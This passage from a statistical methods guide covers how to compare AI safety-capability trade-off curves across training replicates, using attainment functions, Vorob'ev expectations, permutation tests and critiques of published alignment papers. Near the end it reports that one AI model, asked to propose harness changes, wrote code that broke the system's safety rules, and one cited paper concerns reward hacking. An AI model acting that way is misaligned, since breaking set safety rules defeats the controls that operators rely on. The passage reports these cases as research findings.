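The second-order function is hard to plot because its two targets each have two scores, which makes four dimensions. In 2010, López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete knew of no practical study that had used it since the original paper. In safety work, a plot is often unnecessary because a developer usually has only a few pairs of targets in mind and can list them in a table.

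### The Vorob'ev expectation as an average curve

The Vorob'ev expectation, from random set theory, gives an average curve without averaging individual scores. It is the attainment surface with the smallest hypervolume that is at least the average hypervolume of the replicates. Binois, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2015) adapted it to trade-off curves in *Quantifying uncertainty on Pareto fronts with Gaussian Process conditional simulations*, where they used it to measure how uncertain a statistical model still was about a curve's location.

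For method A, the surfaces that at least one, two, three, four and five replicates reach have hypervolumes of 0.73, 0.66, 0.6575, 0.625 and 0.5775, respectively. The replicates' average hypervolume is 0.65, so the Vorob'ev expectation is the third surface, which is also the median. Method B's Vorob'ev expectation is also its median surface.

The attainment level of the chosen surface is the Vorob'ev threshold, which is 60% for both methods. The documentation page *Vorob'ev threshold, expectation and deviation* explains that a threshold far from 50% indicates a skewed distribution. For example, Method C's four successful replicates each have a hypervolume of 0.66 and its failed one has 0.09, for an average of 0.546. Its Vorob'ev expectation is the curve of the successful replicates, with a threshold of 80%. That curve does not reflect the failed replicate, so researchers should always report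 the threshold with it.

They should also report the Vorob'ev deviation, which is the average area that lies under either the expectation or a replicate but not both. It is 0.0375 for A and 0.0185 for B, so A's curves vary about twice as much. The deviation can show differences that hypervolume misses. B's third replicate differs from B's expectation by 0.01 in hypervolume, but the area between them is 0.04, because the replicate is better at the safe end and worse elsewhere.

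Unlike the median surface, the Vorob'ev expectation depends on the reference point, so the median is the simpler choice for most safety comparisons. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) instead describes a curve by its distance from a fixed point in every direction. Researchers can then compare or average replicates one direction at a time.

### When each setting is a separate run

Because each setting in safety training is usually a separate run, researchers can calculate a sweep's attainment from its settings. Let p_j be the chance that a run at setting j meets a given pair of targets. The sweep misses them only if every setting does. If the runs are independent, the probability of that is the product of the individual chances of missing, so

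α = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

for a sweep of k settings.

With five settings that each have a 10% chance, α is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With three settings it is 27%, and with ten it is 65%. A larger sweep therefore looks better even if its individual settings are no better, which is another reason to give both methods the same number of settings.

The formula can also make better use of the data than counting replicates. All five replicates of method B meet the target (0.80, 0.60). The middle setting meets it in four of its five runs, and the strongest setting in one. The formula gives

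1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.84

The count was 100% only because the strongest setting happened to succeed in the replicate where the middle one failed. If the runs are independent, only the researchers' label connects the three runs in a replicate. The same fifteen runs could form 125 different sweeps, and 84% of those meet the target. Because this estimate uses every possible sweep, it depends less than the count on how the researchers grouped the runs.

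### When runs are not independent

The formula overstates attainment when runs in the same replicate tend to succeed or fail together. If five settings each have a 10% chance but always succeed or fail together, the sweep's chance is 10% rather than 41%. Several common practices can cause this:

- **Shared seeds:** using the same seed at every setting may give all the runs the same order of training examples, so an unlucky order can affect the whole sweep.
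- **Shared stages:** if each replicate begins by training one reward model or one intermediate model for all its settings, a flaw in that model affects every run.
- **Several points from one run:** checkpoints, averaged models and models that take the user's priorities from the prompt all inherit the luck of the same training.
- **Adaptive sweeps:** if researchers choose later settings after seeing earlier results, the later runs depend on the earlier ones.

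In all these cases, researchers should count attainment over whole replicates instead of using the formula.

The covariance can help detect such dependence. If only the weakest setting can meet one target and only the strongest can meet another, the covariance between the two targets is zero when the runs are independent. A clearly positive value, such as C's 0.16, suggests that the runs are dependent, though five replicates are too few to be sure. Pairs of targets that the same model can meet are less informative, because their covariance is positive even when the runs are independent.

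### How noisy scores inflate attainment

The EAF uses measured scores, so a model can appear to meet a target because of measurement error. Suppose all five models in a sweep meet the capability target, but each has a true safety of 0.78 and the safety target is 0.80. If the errors in their safety scores are independent, with a standard error of 0.02, each model appears to pass 16% of the time. The chance that at least one appears to pass is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, even though the method never produces a model that is safe enough.

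Errors that make scores too low have little effect when several models are good enough. If the true safety of all five models were 0.82, the sweep would miss the target only if they all scored too low, which would happen about once in ten thousand replicates. Noise therefore tends to raise the attainment of a sweep with several models near the target, but it can lower attainment where only one model is good enough.

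Testing only each replicate's most promising model, on fresh prompts, removes most of this inflation. In the example with a true safety of 0.78, that model would pass 16% of the time instead of 58%. Using four times as many fresh prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.01 and the pass rate to about 2%.

Noise also makes replicates look more different than they are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* separates training randomness from sampling randomness by testing its models at a temperature of 0, where answers contain no sampling randomness, and at 0.7, where both kinds are present. However, errors from the choice of prompts can go unnoticed. If every replicate answers the same 250 prompts and these happen to be easy, all the scores will be too high, and training more replicates won't reveal the error.

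### Software

The calculations take seconds. The free Python and R package moocore (version 0.3.2, released in July 2026) computes the EAF for two or three objectives, the differences between two EAFs, and the Vorob'ev expectation and deviation. Its companion package, mooplot, draws attainment surfaces and difference maps.

*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) presents a smaller package for two objectives that draws the median surface with a band around it. Watanabe wrote it partly because many papers show trade-off curves without showing how they vary between seeds. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for finding language-model designs that suit particular hardware, used the package to plot its attainment surfaces.

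These tools usually treat lower scores as better. Watanabe's package has an option to reverse this for each objective. The Python function for the Vorob'ev expectation, moocore's *vorob_t*, has no such option, so users have to negate every score and the reference point first.

The EAF can also describe how quickly training reaches a given score. In *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) treat running time as the second objective and add the calculation to IOHanalyzer, a platform for analysing optimization algorithms. In safety training, the same calculation would give the share of seeds that had produced a checkpoint with a safety score of at least 0.80 by any given training step.

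## Significance tests for whole curves

With five replicates of each method, B's rate of meeting the target (0.80, 0.60) was 80 percentage points higher than A's. A significance test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Most tests for whole curves rest on the argument that, if the two methods were equivalent, the labels "A" and "B" on the ten replicates would be arbitrary, and any other division into two groups of five would have been equally likely. A permutation test measures the difference between the groups for each of the 252 ways to choose which five curves get the label A. The p-value is the share of these relabellings in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With many replicates, a random sample of relabellings is enough.

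Zitzler and colleagues (2008) describe three ways to measure the difference between curves: an indicator, dominance or attainment functions. They consider tests that don't assume a normal distribution safer, because that assumption has no theoretical basis for these results and is hard to check with fewer than about 100 runs.

### An indicator value for each replicate

The most common test reduces each replicate to one number and compares the two groups of numbers. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolumes are:

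- Method A: 0.660, 0.635, 0.695, 0.605, 0.655
- Method B: 0.6175, 0.620, 0.6275, 0.5825, 0.6225

A's average hypervolume is 0.036 higher than B's. Of the 252 relabellings, 20 give a difference at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 20/252, or 0.079. The Mann–Whitney rank test uses only the order of the ten values. A has the higher hypervolume in 21 of the 25 pairs of one A and one B replicate, which gives a p-value of 0.095.

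The permutation test on averages is usually more powerful because it uses the sizes of the values, while the rank test is less sensitive to a single extreme replicate. Ranks are also convenient when the indicator is capability at a required safety level, because a replicate with no model that reaches that level can be ranked last, even though it has no value to include in an average.

The result depends on the indicator:

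| Indicator | Average, A | Average, B | Ahead | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.650 | 0.614 | A | 0.079 |
| Hypervolume from (0.60, 0.50) | 0.029 | 0.040 | B | 0.095 |
| Capability at safety 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 | B | 0.071 |

None of the three differences is significant at the 5% level. With more replicates, all three might be significant, but the first would still contradict the other two. A significant result supports a claim only about the indicator the researchers tested.

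### Dominance ranking

Dominance ranking compares whole curves without an indicator. Each curve's rank is the number of the other method's curves that are better than it, so lower ranks are better. The test statistic is the difference between the two methods' rank sums.

In an example from the 2008 chapter, two optimizers with three runs each get the ranks (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 3). The first optimizer's curve is therefore better in five of the nine pairs, the second's is better in one, and the other three are incomparable. The usual Mann–Whitney tables don't apply, because incomparable curves can't be put in a single order. Researchers instead have to relabel the curves and recalculate the ranks each time.

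*Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) uses a closely related effect size for runs scored on several measures. It is the probability that the first algorithm's result dominates the second's, minus the probability of the reverse. In the chapter's example, the equivalent figure for curves is 5/9 − 1/9, or 0.44.

For methods A and B, all 25 pairs are incomparable, so every rank is zero and the p-value is 1. If a third method produced A's five curves with every score lowered by 0.10, each original curve would be better than all five lowered ones, and p would be 0.008.

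Zitzler's chapter recommends starting with dominance ranking, because a significant result requires no assumption about users' preferences. In safety comparisons, the test will often find no significant difference, since one unusually safe or capable model is enough to make a curve incomparable with the others.

### The largest gap between two attainment functions

The third test uses the attainment function, the probability that a replicate meets a given pair of targets. Researchers estimate it for each method, find the pair of targets where the two estimates differ most, and use the size of that gap as the test statistic. They then relabel the replicates, recalculate both functions and record the new largest gap, which may be at a different pair.

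The largest gap between A and B is 0.80. A gap at least that large appears in 46 of the 252 relabellings, so p is 0.18. Even arbitrary groups of five often differ greatly at one target or more when there are so many to search.

Fonseca and colleagues applied this test in 2005 to two pairs of algorithms, using 10,000 random relabellings. The first pair was the two genetic algorithms for designing a controller, one of which forced its solutions to spread out. The second pair was two local searches for a travelling salesman problem with 100 cities and two objectives. They also ran a second-order version of the test on each pair, based on the largest gap between the algorithms in the probability of meeting two targets in the same run.

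| Algorithms compared | Runs of each | Largest gap, single targets | p | Largest gap, pairs of targets | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms | 21 | 0.571 | 0.091 | 0.762 | 0.016 |
| Local searches | 25 | 0.680 | 0.004 | 0.840 | 0.002 |

The gap of 0.571 means that one genetic algorithm met some target in 12 more of its 21 runs than the other did. That wasn't enough to reject the hypothesis of equal attainment functions, but the second-order test found a significant difference. The algorithm that spread out its solutions was more likely to meet the pairs of targets where the two differed. For the local searches, both tests gave clear results in favour of the version that considered more possible changes at each step.

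A and B show the same pattern as the genetic algorithms. All five B replicates meet both (0.80, 0.60) and (0.85, 0.50). No A replicate meets both, because only the third meets the first target and it misses the second. The second-order gap is therefore at its maximum of 1.0. Ten of the 252 relabellings give a gap this large, so p is 0.040, compared with 0.18 for single targets.

A second-order test uses more of the information in each curve, so Fonseca and colleagues expected it to be more powerful. Computing its thresholds took 6.5 hours for the genetic algorithms and 40 days for the local searches, whose curves averaged about 2,400 points or more. Computing time is not an obstacle for sweeps of three to ten models. Running both the first-order and second-order tests and reporting whichever gives the smaller p-value would raise the rate of false findings, so researchers should choose one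 in advance.

### The fewest replicates that can give a significant result

With few replicates, a permutation test cannot reach significance however different the methods are. If every replicate of one method beats every replicate of the other, only swapping all the labels gives an equally extreme result. With n replicates of each method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n curves from 2n.

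In a paired design, each replicate of one method is matched with a replicate of the other, usually trained with the same seeds. The test takes the difference within each pair and tries every combination of signs for these differences. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Replicates of each method | Relabellings | Smallest p, unpaired | Sign combinations | Smallest p, paired |
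|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

Three replicates of each method are therefore never enough for a two-sided test to reach significance at the 5% level, and a paired test needs at least six pairs. The groups can differ in size. If an older method already has five replicates, three of a new one allow 56 relabellings, so a rank test can give a p-value as low as 0.036.

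If replicates 1 to 5 of A and B were matched by seed, A would have the higher hypervolume in all five pairs, and the sign-flip test would still give p = 0.063. A paired t-test on the same differences would give about 0.017. Its p-value is lower because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which we cannot confirm from five pairs.

The paired t-test and the sign-flip test differ more when there are only three pairs. *PolicyLong* (2026), which trains language models to handle long texts, compares two methods on three matched seeds and finds an average gain of 1.67 points. A paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.004, while the smallest p-value a sign-flip test could give is 0.25. The gain is probably real, because it is about ten times each method's standard deviation between seeds. But the p-value of 0.004 depends heavily on the assumption that the differences between pairs are normally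 distributed.

A test that meets these minimums can still easily miss a real difference. With four replicates of each method, the rank test is significant only if the same method does better in all 16 pairs. With five, the other method can do better in at most two of the 25 pairs. Even a t-test with five replicates of each method has 80% power only if the methods differ by about two standard deviations. To detect a difference of one standard deviation with the same power, it needs 17 replicates of each.

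### What to shuffle

A claim about a training method is about what would happen if someone trained with it again, so the test should relabel replicates. Relabelling prompts or individual answers tests whether two particular models differ.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and capability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher trains one model with each method and tests both on 5,000 questions. At an accuracy of about 65%, an unpaired test that treats the questions as the sample will give a significant difference about 53% of the time. More questions would raise this rate, because the two models do differ, but only because of variation between training runs.

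*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, follows this principle. It averages each run's checkpoints within a training phase before comparing seeds, and notes that 200 test questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds. Similarly, *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) evaluates ten paired seeds on two text collections and counts them as ten replications rather than twenty.

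*Swarm Intelligence for Chemical Reaction Optimisation* (2025) pools hypervolumes from all seeds and all stages of each run into one test. With 20 seeds and six stages, the test uses 120 values from only 20 independent runs. A run that is ahead at one stage is usually ahead at the next, so the p-values are probably too small.

Some studies train each model only once, so they have no replicates to shuffle. Examples are *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), an alignment paper that calls repeated training "computationally prohibitive", and *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026).

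### When each setting is a separate run

The arbitrary grouping of independent runs into replicates can affect a test's result. For example, the second-order gap between A and B shrinks from 1.0 to 0.72 when averaged over each method's 125 possible sweeps, because 84% of B's sweeps and 12% of A's meet both targets. The permutation test is still valid if the researchers fixed the grouping before training. If they regroup the runs after seeing the scores, they can search for a favourable p-value.

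The 125 possible sweeps reuse the same fifteen runs, so treating them as independent replicates would make almost any difference look significant. Researchers can use the average across the sweeps as an estimate and calculate its uncertainty by resampling the runs within each setting.

Separate runs can also make a test more sensitive if the settings of the two methods correspond. Suppose two methods use the same weights on refusals and differ only in the source of their training examples. If the methods are equivalent, the method labels are arbitrary at each weight, so researchers can relabel the runs at each weight separately. Three runs per method at each of three weights then allow 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 relabellings instead of 20, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.00025. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026), which compares optimizers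 for building design, uses a stratified test of this kind to combine results from three population sizes without mixing them.

Permuting method labels run by run doesn't work if one method's setting is a refusal weight and the other's is a penalty, because their runs can't be paired. It also fails if the runs in a replicate share a reward model or another training stage. In both cases, all the runs in a sweep must keep the same label.

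### Resampling seeds and prompts together

Shuffling replicates accounts for variation between training runs, but all the replicates usually answer the same prompts. A method could win because those prompts happen to suit it. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released 25 versions of the language model BERT trained with different seeds, introduced a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that covers both sources of error. Adapted to trade-off curves, it has four steps:

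1. Draw five replicates at random from each method's five, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of prompts in the same way, and use it for every model of both methods.
3. Recalculate each model's scores, each replicate's curve and its indicator.
4. Average the indicator for each method and subtract one average from the other.

Repeating this a few thousand times gives a set of differences, and the middle 95% form a confidence interval. If the replicates are paired by seed, each draw uses the same seeds for both methods.

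*The MultiBERTs* shows how much it matters to resample both training seeds and test items. It compared two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The second lowered the bias score from 0.256 to 0.192. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. The strong result from resampling only the seeds therefore depended on treating the 60 occupations as the only ones that mattered. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) resamples only the test examples and averages over the seeds, so its intervals apply to the models it trained but not to new training runs.

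The Multi-Bootstrap is unreliable with five replicates, because its guarantee holds only for large numbers of seeds and examples. For A's lead of 0.036 in hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), a t-interval runs from −0.005 to 0.077. A bootstrap of the replicates alone gives roughly 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero and so wrongly suggests that the lead is significant. The guarantee also applies only to scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, so it does not cover hypervolume. Resampling the prompts adds noise to already noisy scores, which tends to inflate the resampled curves.

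### Testing which method is better

A significant gap between attainment functions shows that the methods differ at some target, but not which method is better, because the test uses only the size of the gap. A and B differ by 0.80 at two targets. B leads at (0.80, 0.60), and A leads at (0.55, 0.80), which four A replicates and no B replicates meet. Even if more replicates made both gaps significant, each method would be better for some users.

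Fonseca and Fleming found differences in both directions when they compared the genetic algorithms in 1996. They ran a separate median test at each point along the pooled median surface. The differences at the ends and in the middle of the curve were significant at the 95% confidence level, but the one in the middle was not at 99%. They warned that running many related tests makes the overall confidence level hard to determine. The p-value of 0.091 from the 2005 test shows the effect of correcting for the whole search.

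A non-significant gap doesn't show that the methods are equivalent either. One reason is that the attainment function does not fully describe how a method's curves vary, as Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues point out.

Showing that one method's attainment is at least as high as another's at every target would take far more replicates than safety researchers can run. In the local search experiment, with 25 runs of each algorithm, a difference in attainment had to exceed 0.56 to be significant, so a method could be 50 percentage points worse at some target without the test detecting it.

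Dominance ranking does test direction. A significant result means that one method's curves are better than the other's more often than the reverse, although most pairs of curves may still be incomparable. Researchers can also choose a few required safety levels in advance, such as 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. They test whether the new method's capability is no more than a small margin lower at each level, and whether it is higher at one level named beforehand. Every test must succeed, so they don't need to correct for multiple testing. The result covers only the chosen levels, but researchers can choose the ones that developers care about.

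*Swarm Intelligence for Chemical Reaction Optimisation* runs one-sided tests in both directions, alongside a two-sided test, to find the direction of a difference. Each one-sided test then needs a threshold of 2.5%, which makes the pair equivalent to a two-sided test at 5%.

Several indicators can also be tested together. Wang, Hernández Castellanos and Eftimov (2020), in *On Statistical Analysis of MOEAs with Multiple Performance Indicators*, compare the joint distribution of two indicators, because algorithms can overlap on each indicator separately and still be clearly distinct on the two combined. They then decide which algorithm is better using the weighted sum of the indicators that best separates the algorithms. The weights varied widely between problems, and they reflect where the algorithms differ most, which may not be what users value.

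*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) reviews a test by de Campos and Benavoli that records which method wins on each measure separately, then checks whether the most frequent pattern of wins is truly more likely than the others. If the measures are two safety levels, the pattern might be "A wins at 0.60 and B wins at 0.80", which describes incomparable curves better than naming an overall winner.

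### Several methods, indicators and targets

Every additional test increases the chance of a false finding. According to Zitzler's chapter, if a study runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The number of tests grows quickly in comparisons of curves. Five methods make ten pairs, so testing each pair on three indicators takes 30 tests.

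The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

Such corrections raise the minimum number of replicates. With five replicates of each method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which can stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests but not for seven. Five replicates are therefore enough to compare a new method with four older ones on one indicator, but comparing all ten pairs of these methods takes at least six replicates of each. In *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm*, all five runs of one program's version of an algorithm had a higher hypervolume than all five of another's. Holm's correction raised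 the p-value for this difference from 0.008 to 0.032.

Papers differ in whether they correct for multiple comparisons. *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026) uses an uncorrected t-test on five runs for each problem, following the convention of its benchmark. Wang and colleagues applied Holm's correction across 25 combinations of model and test when they evaluated *ROM*, a method that stops reasoning models from overthinking. They measured higher accuracy with ROM than with the unmodified model in 22 of the 25, and the difference was significant in 14 after correction.

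The largest-gap test already corrects for the number of targets, because every relabelling repeats the search over all of them. It extends to several indicators by putting them on a common scale, taking the largest difference across all of them in each relabelling, and comparing the largest difference under the real labels with that distribution. This is usually less strict than a Bonferroni correction when the indicators are closely related.

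The best way to limit the correction is to run fewer tests. If researchers name one main indicator before training and label the rest as exploratory, only the main comparisons need correcting. Otherwise, a Bonferroni correction for the three tests on A and B raises the smallest p-value from 0.071 to 0.21.

### Effect sizes and intervals

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. A₁₂, a common effect size, is the probability that a random replicate of one method scores higher than a random replicate of the other, counting ties as half. For hypervolume measured from (0, 0), A beats B in 21 of 25 pairs, so A₁₂ is 0.84. *Data-Driven Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization Based on Multiple-Gradient Descent for Disconnected Pareto Fronts* (2022) counts an A₁₂ of 0.71 or more as a large effect. With five replicates per method, an A₁₂ of 0.84 is large by this threshold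 but not statistically significant.

A₁₂ also doesn't show how much better a method is. In one comparison in *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm*, A₁₂ was 0.96 and the corrected p-value was 0.016, but the difference in hypervolume was only 0.9%. The paper also reports the lowest energy use each optimizer achieved while meeting limits on overheating and daylight. Fourteen of the 18 optimizers came within 2 kWh per square metre per year of the best result, a difference smaller than the building model's error. On this measure, the optimizer ranked eighth by hypervolume came third, and the one ranked third came fourteenth.

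A difference in meaningful units, with a confidence interval, is more useful than a p-value alone. At a required safety of 0.80, B's average capability is 11 percentage points higher than A's, with a 95% t-interval from about −1 to 23 points. A reader who saw only the p-value of 0.071 might dismiss the difference. The interval shows that B may be much better at this safety level and is unlikely to be much worse, so training more replicates would be worthwhile.

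*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first compared five methods with three seeds each, then added six more seeds in each of four environments and reported 95% intervals. Some of its comparisons still did not reach significance. It summarised the nine seeds by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the results, here two at each end. This makes the average more stable when a few runs are extreme, but it can also leave out as many as two failures in nine, and a developer assessing a safety method may need to know about occasional failures.

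## What published safety comparisons establish

Recent alignment papers support their claims of a better trade-off in very different ways. The six examples here are not a survey. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) corrects a model's tendency to refuse as the model writes, without further training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains one model that takes the user's priorities from the prompt. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and tunes the software around it. *EvoPref* (Guo and colleagues) evolves a population of language models. *APEX* trains an image generator and has no safety objective, but its main result is a hypervolume. The last is OpenAI's claim that o1 was a Pareto improvement on rival models.

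| Paper | One point is | Repeats | Indicator and reference point | Test | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deliberative alignment* (o1) | one company's released model | none | none | none, only error bars | o1 is safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on automated labels, but not clearly on human ones |
| Tran and colleagues | one trained model, with or without the correction | the correction, three times | hypervolume, with a misprinted reference point | none | the correction helps these twelve models |
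| Lee and colleagues | one model's answers under one stated priority | five seeds | hypervolume, from the worst scores of all methods | none | a larger hypervolume than four other methods on two of three tasks |
| *APEX* | the final model of one run | none | hypervolume, from the starting model or from early training | none | one model beats another on three of four scores |
| Mukherjee and Tanjim | one target model's average over 17 task sets | none | hypervolume, with no reference point given | none | more accuracy and safety than a search for accuracy alone, for more computation |
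| Guo and colleagues | one evolved model | 30 runs | share of prompt groups served | Wilcoxon and Friedman | a set of models serves more prompt groups than a single model |

### One model for each method

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024), an influential early method, treats helpfulness and safety as separate goals. It trains a reward model for each and maximises helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety. The team released three versions from successive rounds of data collection and training rather than from a sweep.

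Tran and colleagues compared these versions with their own model and with SACPO, a later method that trains directly on pairs of answers. All of them started from the same model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to the starting model's, and how often two judge models rated each model's answers to adult-content prompts as safe.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safe answers, MD-Judge | Safe answers, Llama Guard 3 |
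|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.299 | 0.520 |
| Safe RLHF, version 1 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.765 |
| Safe RLHF, version 2 | 0.403 | 0.779 | 0.941 |
| Safe RLHF, version 3 | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.926 |
| SACPO | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.789 |
| Tran's model | 0.671 | 0.765 | 0.907 |

None of the Safe RLHF versions dominates another, and version 2 is less helpful than the model it started from. Tran's model dominates version 3 according to MD-Judge but not according to Llama Guard 3. All the safety scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 204, so version 3's lead on Llama Guard 3 amounts to four prompts, which is well within sampling error.

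Under either judge, SACPO is slightly more helpful than Tran's model but less safe, and version 2 is slightly safer but less helpful, so Tran's model is incomparable with both. Tran and colleagues claim a better balance between helpfulness and safety, and many developers would agree, since their model is only one point less helpful than SACPO and 21 points safer on MD-Judge. But that preference depends on how developers weigh the two goals, because Tran's model does not dominate SACPO. Tran and colleagues also had twelve trained models to choose from for the table, which gives their method more chances at a lucky score than a rival with a single released model.

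In *APEX*, too, neither of the two main models is better on every measure. The paper compares its method, which adjusts the weights of four goals during training, with training at fixed equal weights. The APEX model scores higher on human preference, image quality and aesthetics, but it renders text less accurately (0.83 against 0.88). Someone who needs a text accuracy of at least 0.85 would have to choose the fixed-weight model.

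### Curves that do not come from a sweep

Rewarded soups, the parameter-averaging method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, greatly reduced the compute needed to draw a trade-off curve. Lee and colleagues measured the compute needed for an eleven-point curve between harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each point took 102 GPU-hours, a rewarded soup took 18.5, and their own method, MAESTRO, took 9.

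MAESTRO trains a single model on prompts that begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it keeps shifting the mix of priorities towards those on which the model currently performs worst, whereas earlier methods of this kind fix the mix beforehand. To draw the curve, the researchers change the percentages in steps of ten and average the model's scores at each step. All eleven points therefore come from one training run and count as one replicate.

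Rival methods had more computing time than MAESTRO, so extra computing time doesn't explain MAESTRO's results. Lee and colleagues also tuned the strongest competitor, Bone Soups, which is a refinement of rewarded soups. They ran it at a setting of 0.7 because its curve collapsed at 0.6, the value its own paper suggests. They then retrained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better curve at each.

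The curves in *MoMHa* come from tests of harnesses, the code that builds prompts, calls a language model and reads its answers. Mukherjee and Tanjim had an AI coding agent rewrite the harness about 100 times for most kinds of task, and kept a change only if it improved a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and token use (the amount of text the model has to process). They tested the final harnesses on twelve language models from four families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Each method's hypervolume is calculated from twelve points, one for each of these models.

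A company that uses one of the twelve target models gets only that model's point and cannot choose another along the curve. Even a harness with nothing to adjust would produce a twelve-point curve, because the target models differ in accuracy, safety and answer length. The hypervolume mixes those differences with the effect of the harness. Mukherjee and Tanjim also compare the harnesses on each target model separately, which avoids this problem. On a combined score, MoMHa was the best of eleven methods on eight of the twelve models.

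The main comparison is between MoMHa and an earlier system that searches for accuracy alone. On average across the target models, MoMHa raised accuracy from 53.1% to 64.1% and the safety score from 0.569 to 0.781, but it also raised token use from 522 to 629 per example. Neither system dominates on these averages, although most users would probably accept a fifth more tokens for gains of that size.

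EvoPref offers a real choice of models. Guo and colleagues report that its median coverage, the share of prompt groups that a method serves well, is 82.5%, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, the best of the standard methods. A set of models has an advantage on this measure over the single model that ORPO returns.

### What a new seed repeats

Tran and colleagues' appendix "Significance testing" reports the average hypervolume over three seeds, with standard deviations, but no significance test or p-value. They didn't retrain the models for each seed.

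Their method, TSDI, is based on the observation that safety training makes words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" more likely whatever the prompt. It measures this bias by feeding 500 sequences of random words to the model before and after safety training and averaging the change in each word's score. It then subtracts that average from the scores of the first 20 words (strictly, tokens) of every answer. The three seeds repeat this correction on the same twelve trained models, which cover four strengths and three lengths of safety training.

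| Category of harmful prompt | Judge | Without TSDI | With TSDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | MD-Judge | 0.8458 ± 0.0000 | 0.9308 ± 0.0110 |
| Trade and compliance | MD-Judge | 0.8342 ± 0.0000 | 1.0070 ± 0.0104 |
| Security threats | MD-Judge | 0.9286 ± 0.0029 | 1.0455 ± 0.0113 |
| Adult content | Llama Guard 3 | 0.9323 ± 0.0000 | 0.9993 ± 0.0052 |
| Trade and compliance | Llama Guard 3 | 0.9626 ± 0.0000 | 1.0837 ± 0.0097 |
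| Security threats | Llama Guard 3 | 0.9261 ± 0.0023 | 1.0384 ± 0.0109 |

The zeros mean that the uncorrected models did not change between seeds. The small deviations for security threats probably come from rescaling the scores. If a corrected model has the best or worst score in that category, a new seed changes the limits of the scale and therefore the hypervolume of the uncorrected models.

The three seeds therefore show that the random part of TSDI hardly matters, but not how much the gain would vary if someone trained the models again. Tran and colleagues also trained models on a cleaned dataset, without 577 of the 26,872 examples, and TSDI improved the trade-off there too. This is closer to a replicate than the three seeds are, because it involved new training.

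*APEX* reports single runs and describes this as standard practice. Single runs may be enough for the main comparison, where some differences are large, but they are weak evidence for the smaller findings. *APEX* concludes that three components of its method are all necessary because removing any one of them lowered the hypervolume by 10% to 15%. Without a second seed, nobody can tell whether a change that size exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

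For a harness, the equivalent of retraining is a new search. Mukherjee and Tanjim came close to this when they repeated the search on three kinds of task with different AI models proposing the changes. On a combined score of accuracy, safety and token cost, the harnesses compared as follows:

| Model proposing the changes | Mathematics | Coding | Refusing illegal requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.606 | 0.530 |
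| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.239 | 0.372 | 0.953 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.797 |

A fourth proposer, GPT-5.4, wrote code that broke the system's safety rules on two of the three tasks and scored zero on both. Mukherjee and Tanjim conclude that the search works with different proposers. The table also shows that different searches can reach very different scores. MoMHa's average lead over the next-best method across ten kinds of task was 0.060, much less than most of the differences between searches on a single task. Averaging over ten kinds of task reduces this variation, but measuring the reduction would require repeated searches with the same proposer.

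Guo and colleagues report medians over 30 independent runs, far more than the other papers use. Repeating the full training 30 times for each of the nine methods would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, at 48 GPU-hours per run. The 30 runs support a claim about training methods only to the extent that each run includes new training.

### Reference points and the size of a lead

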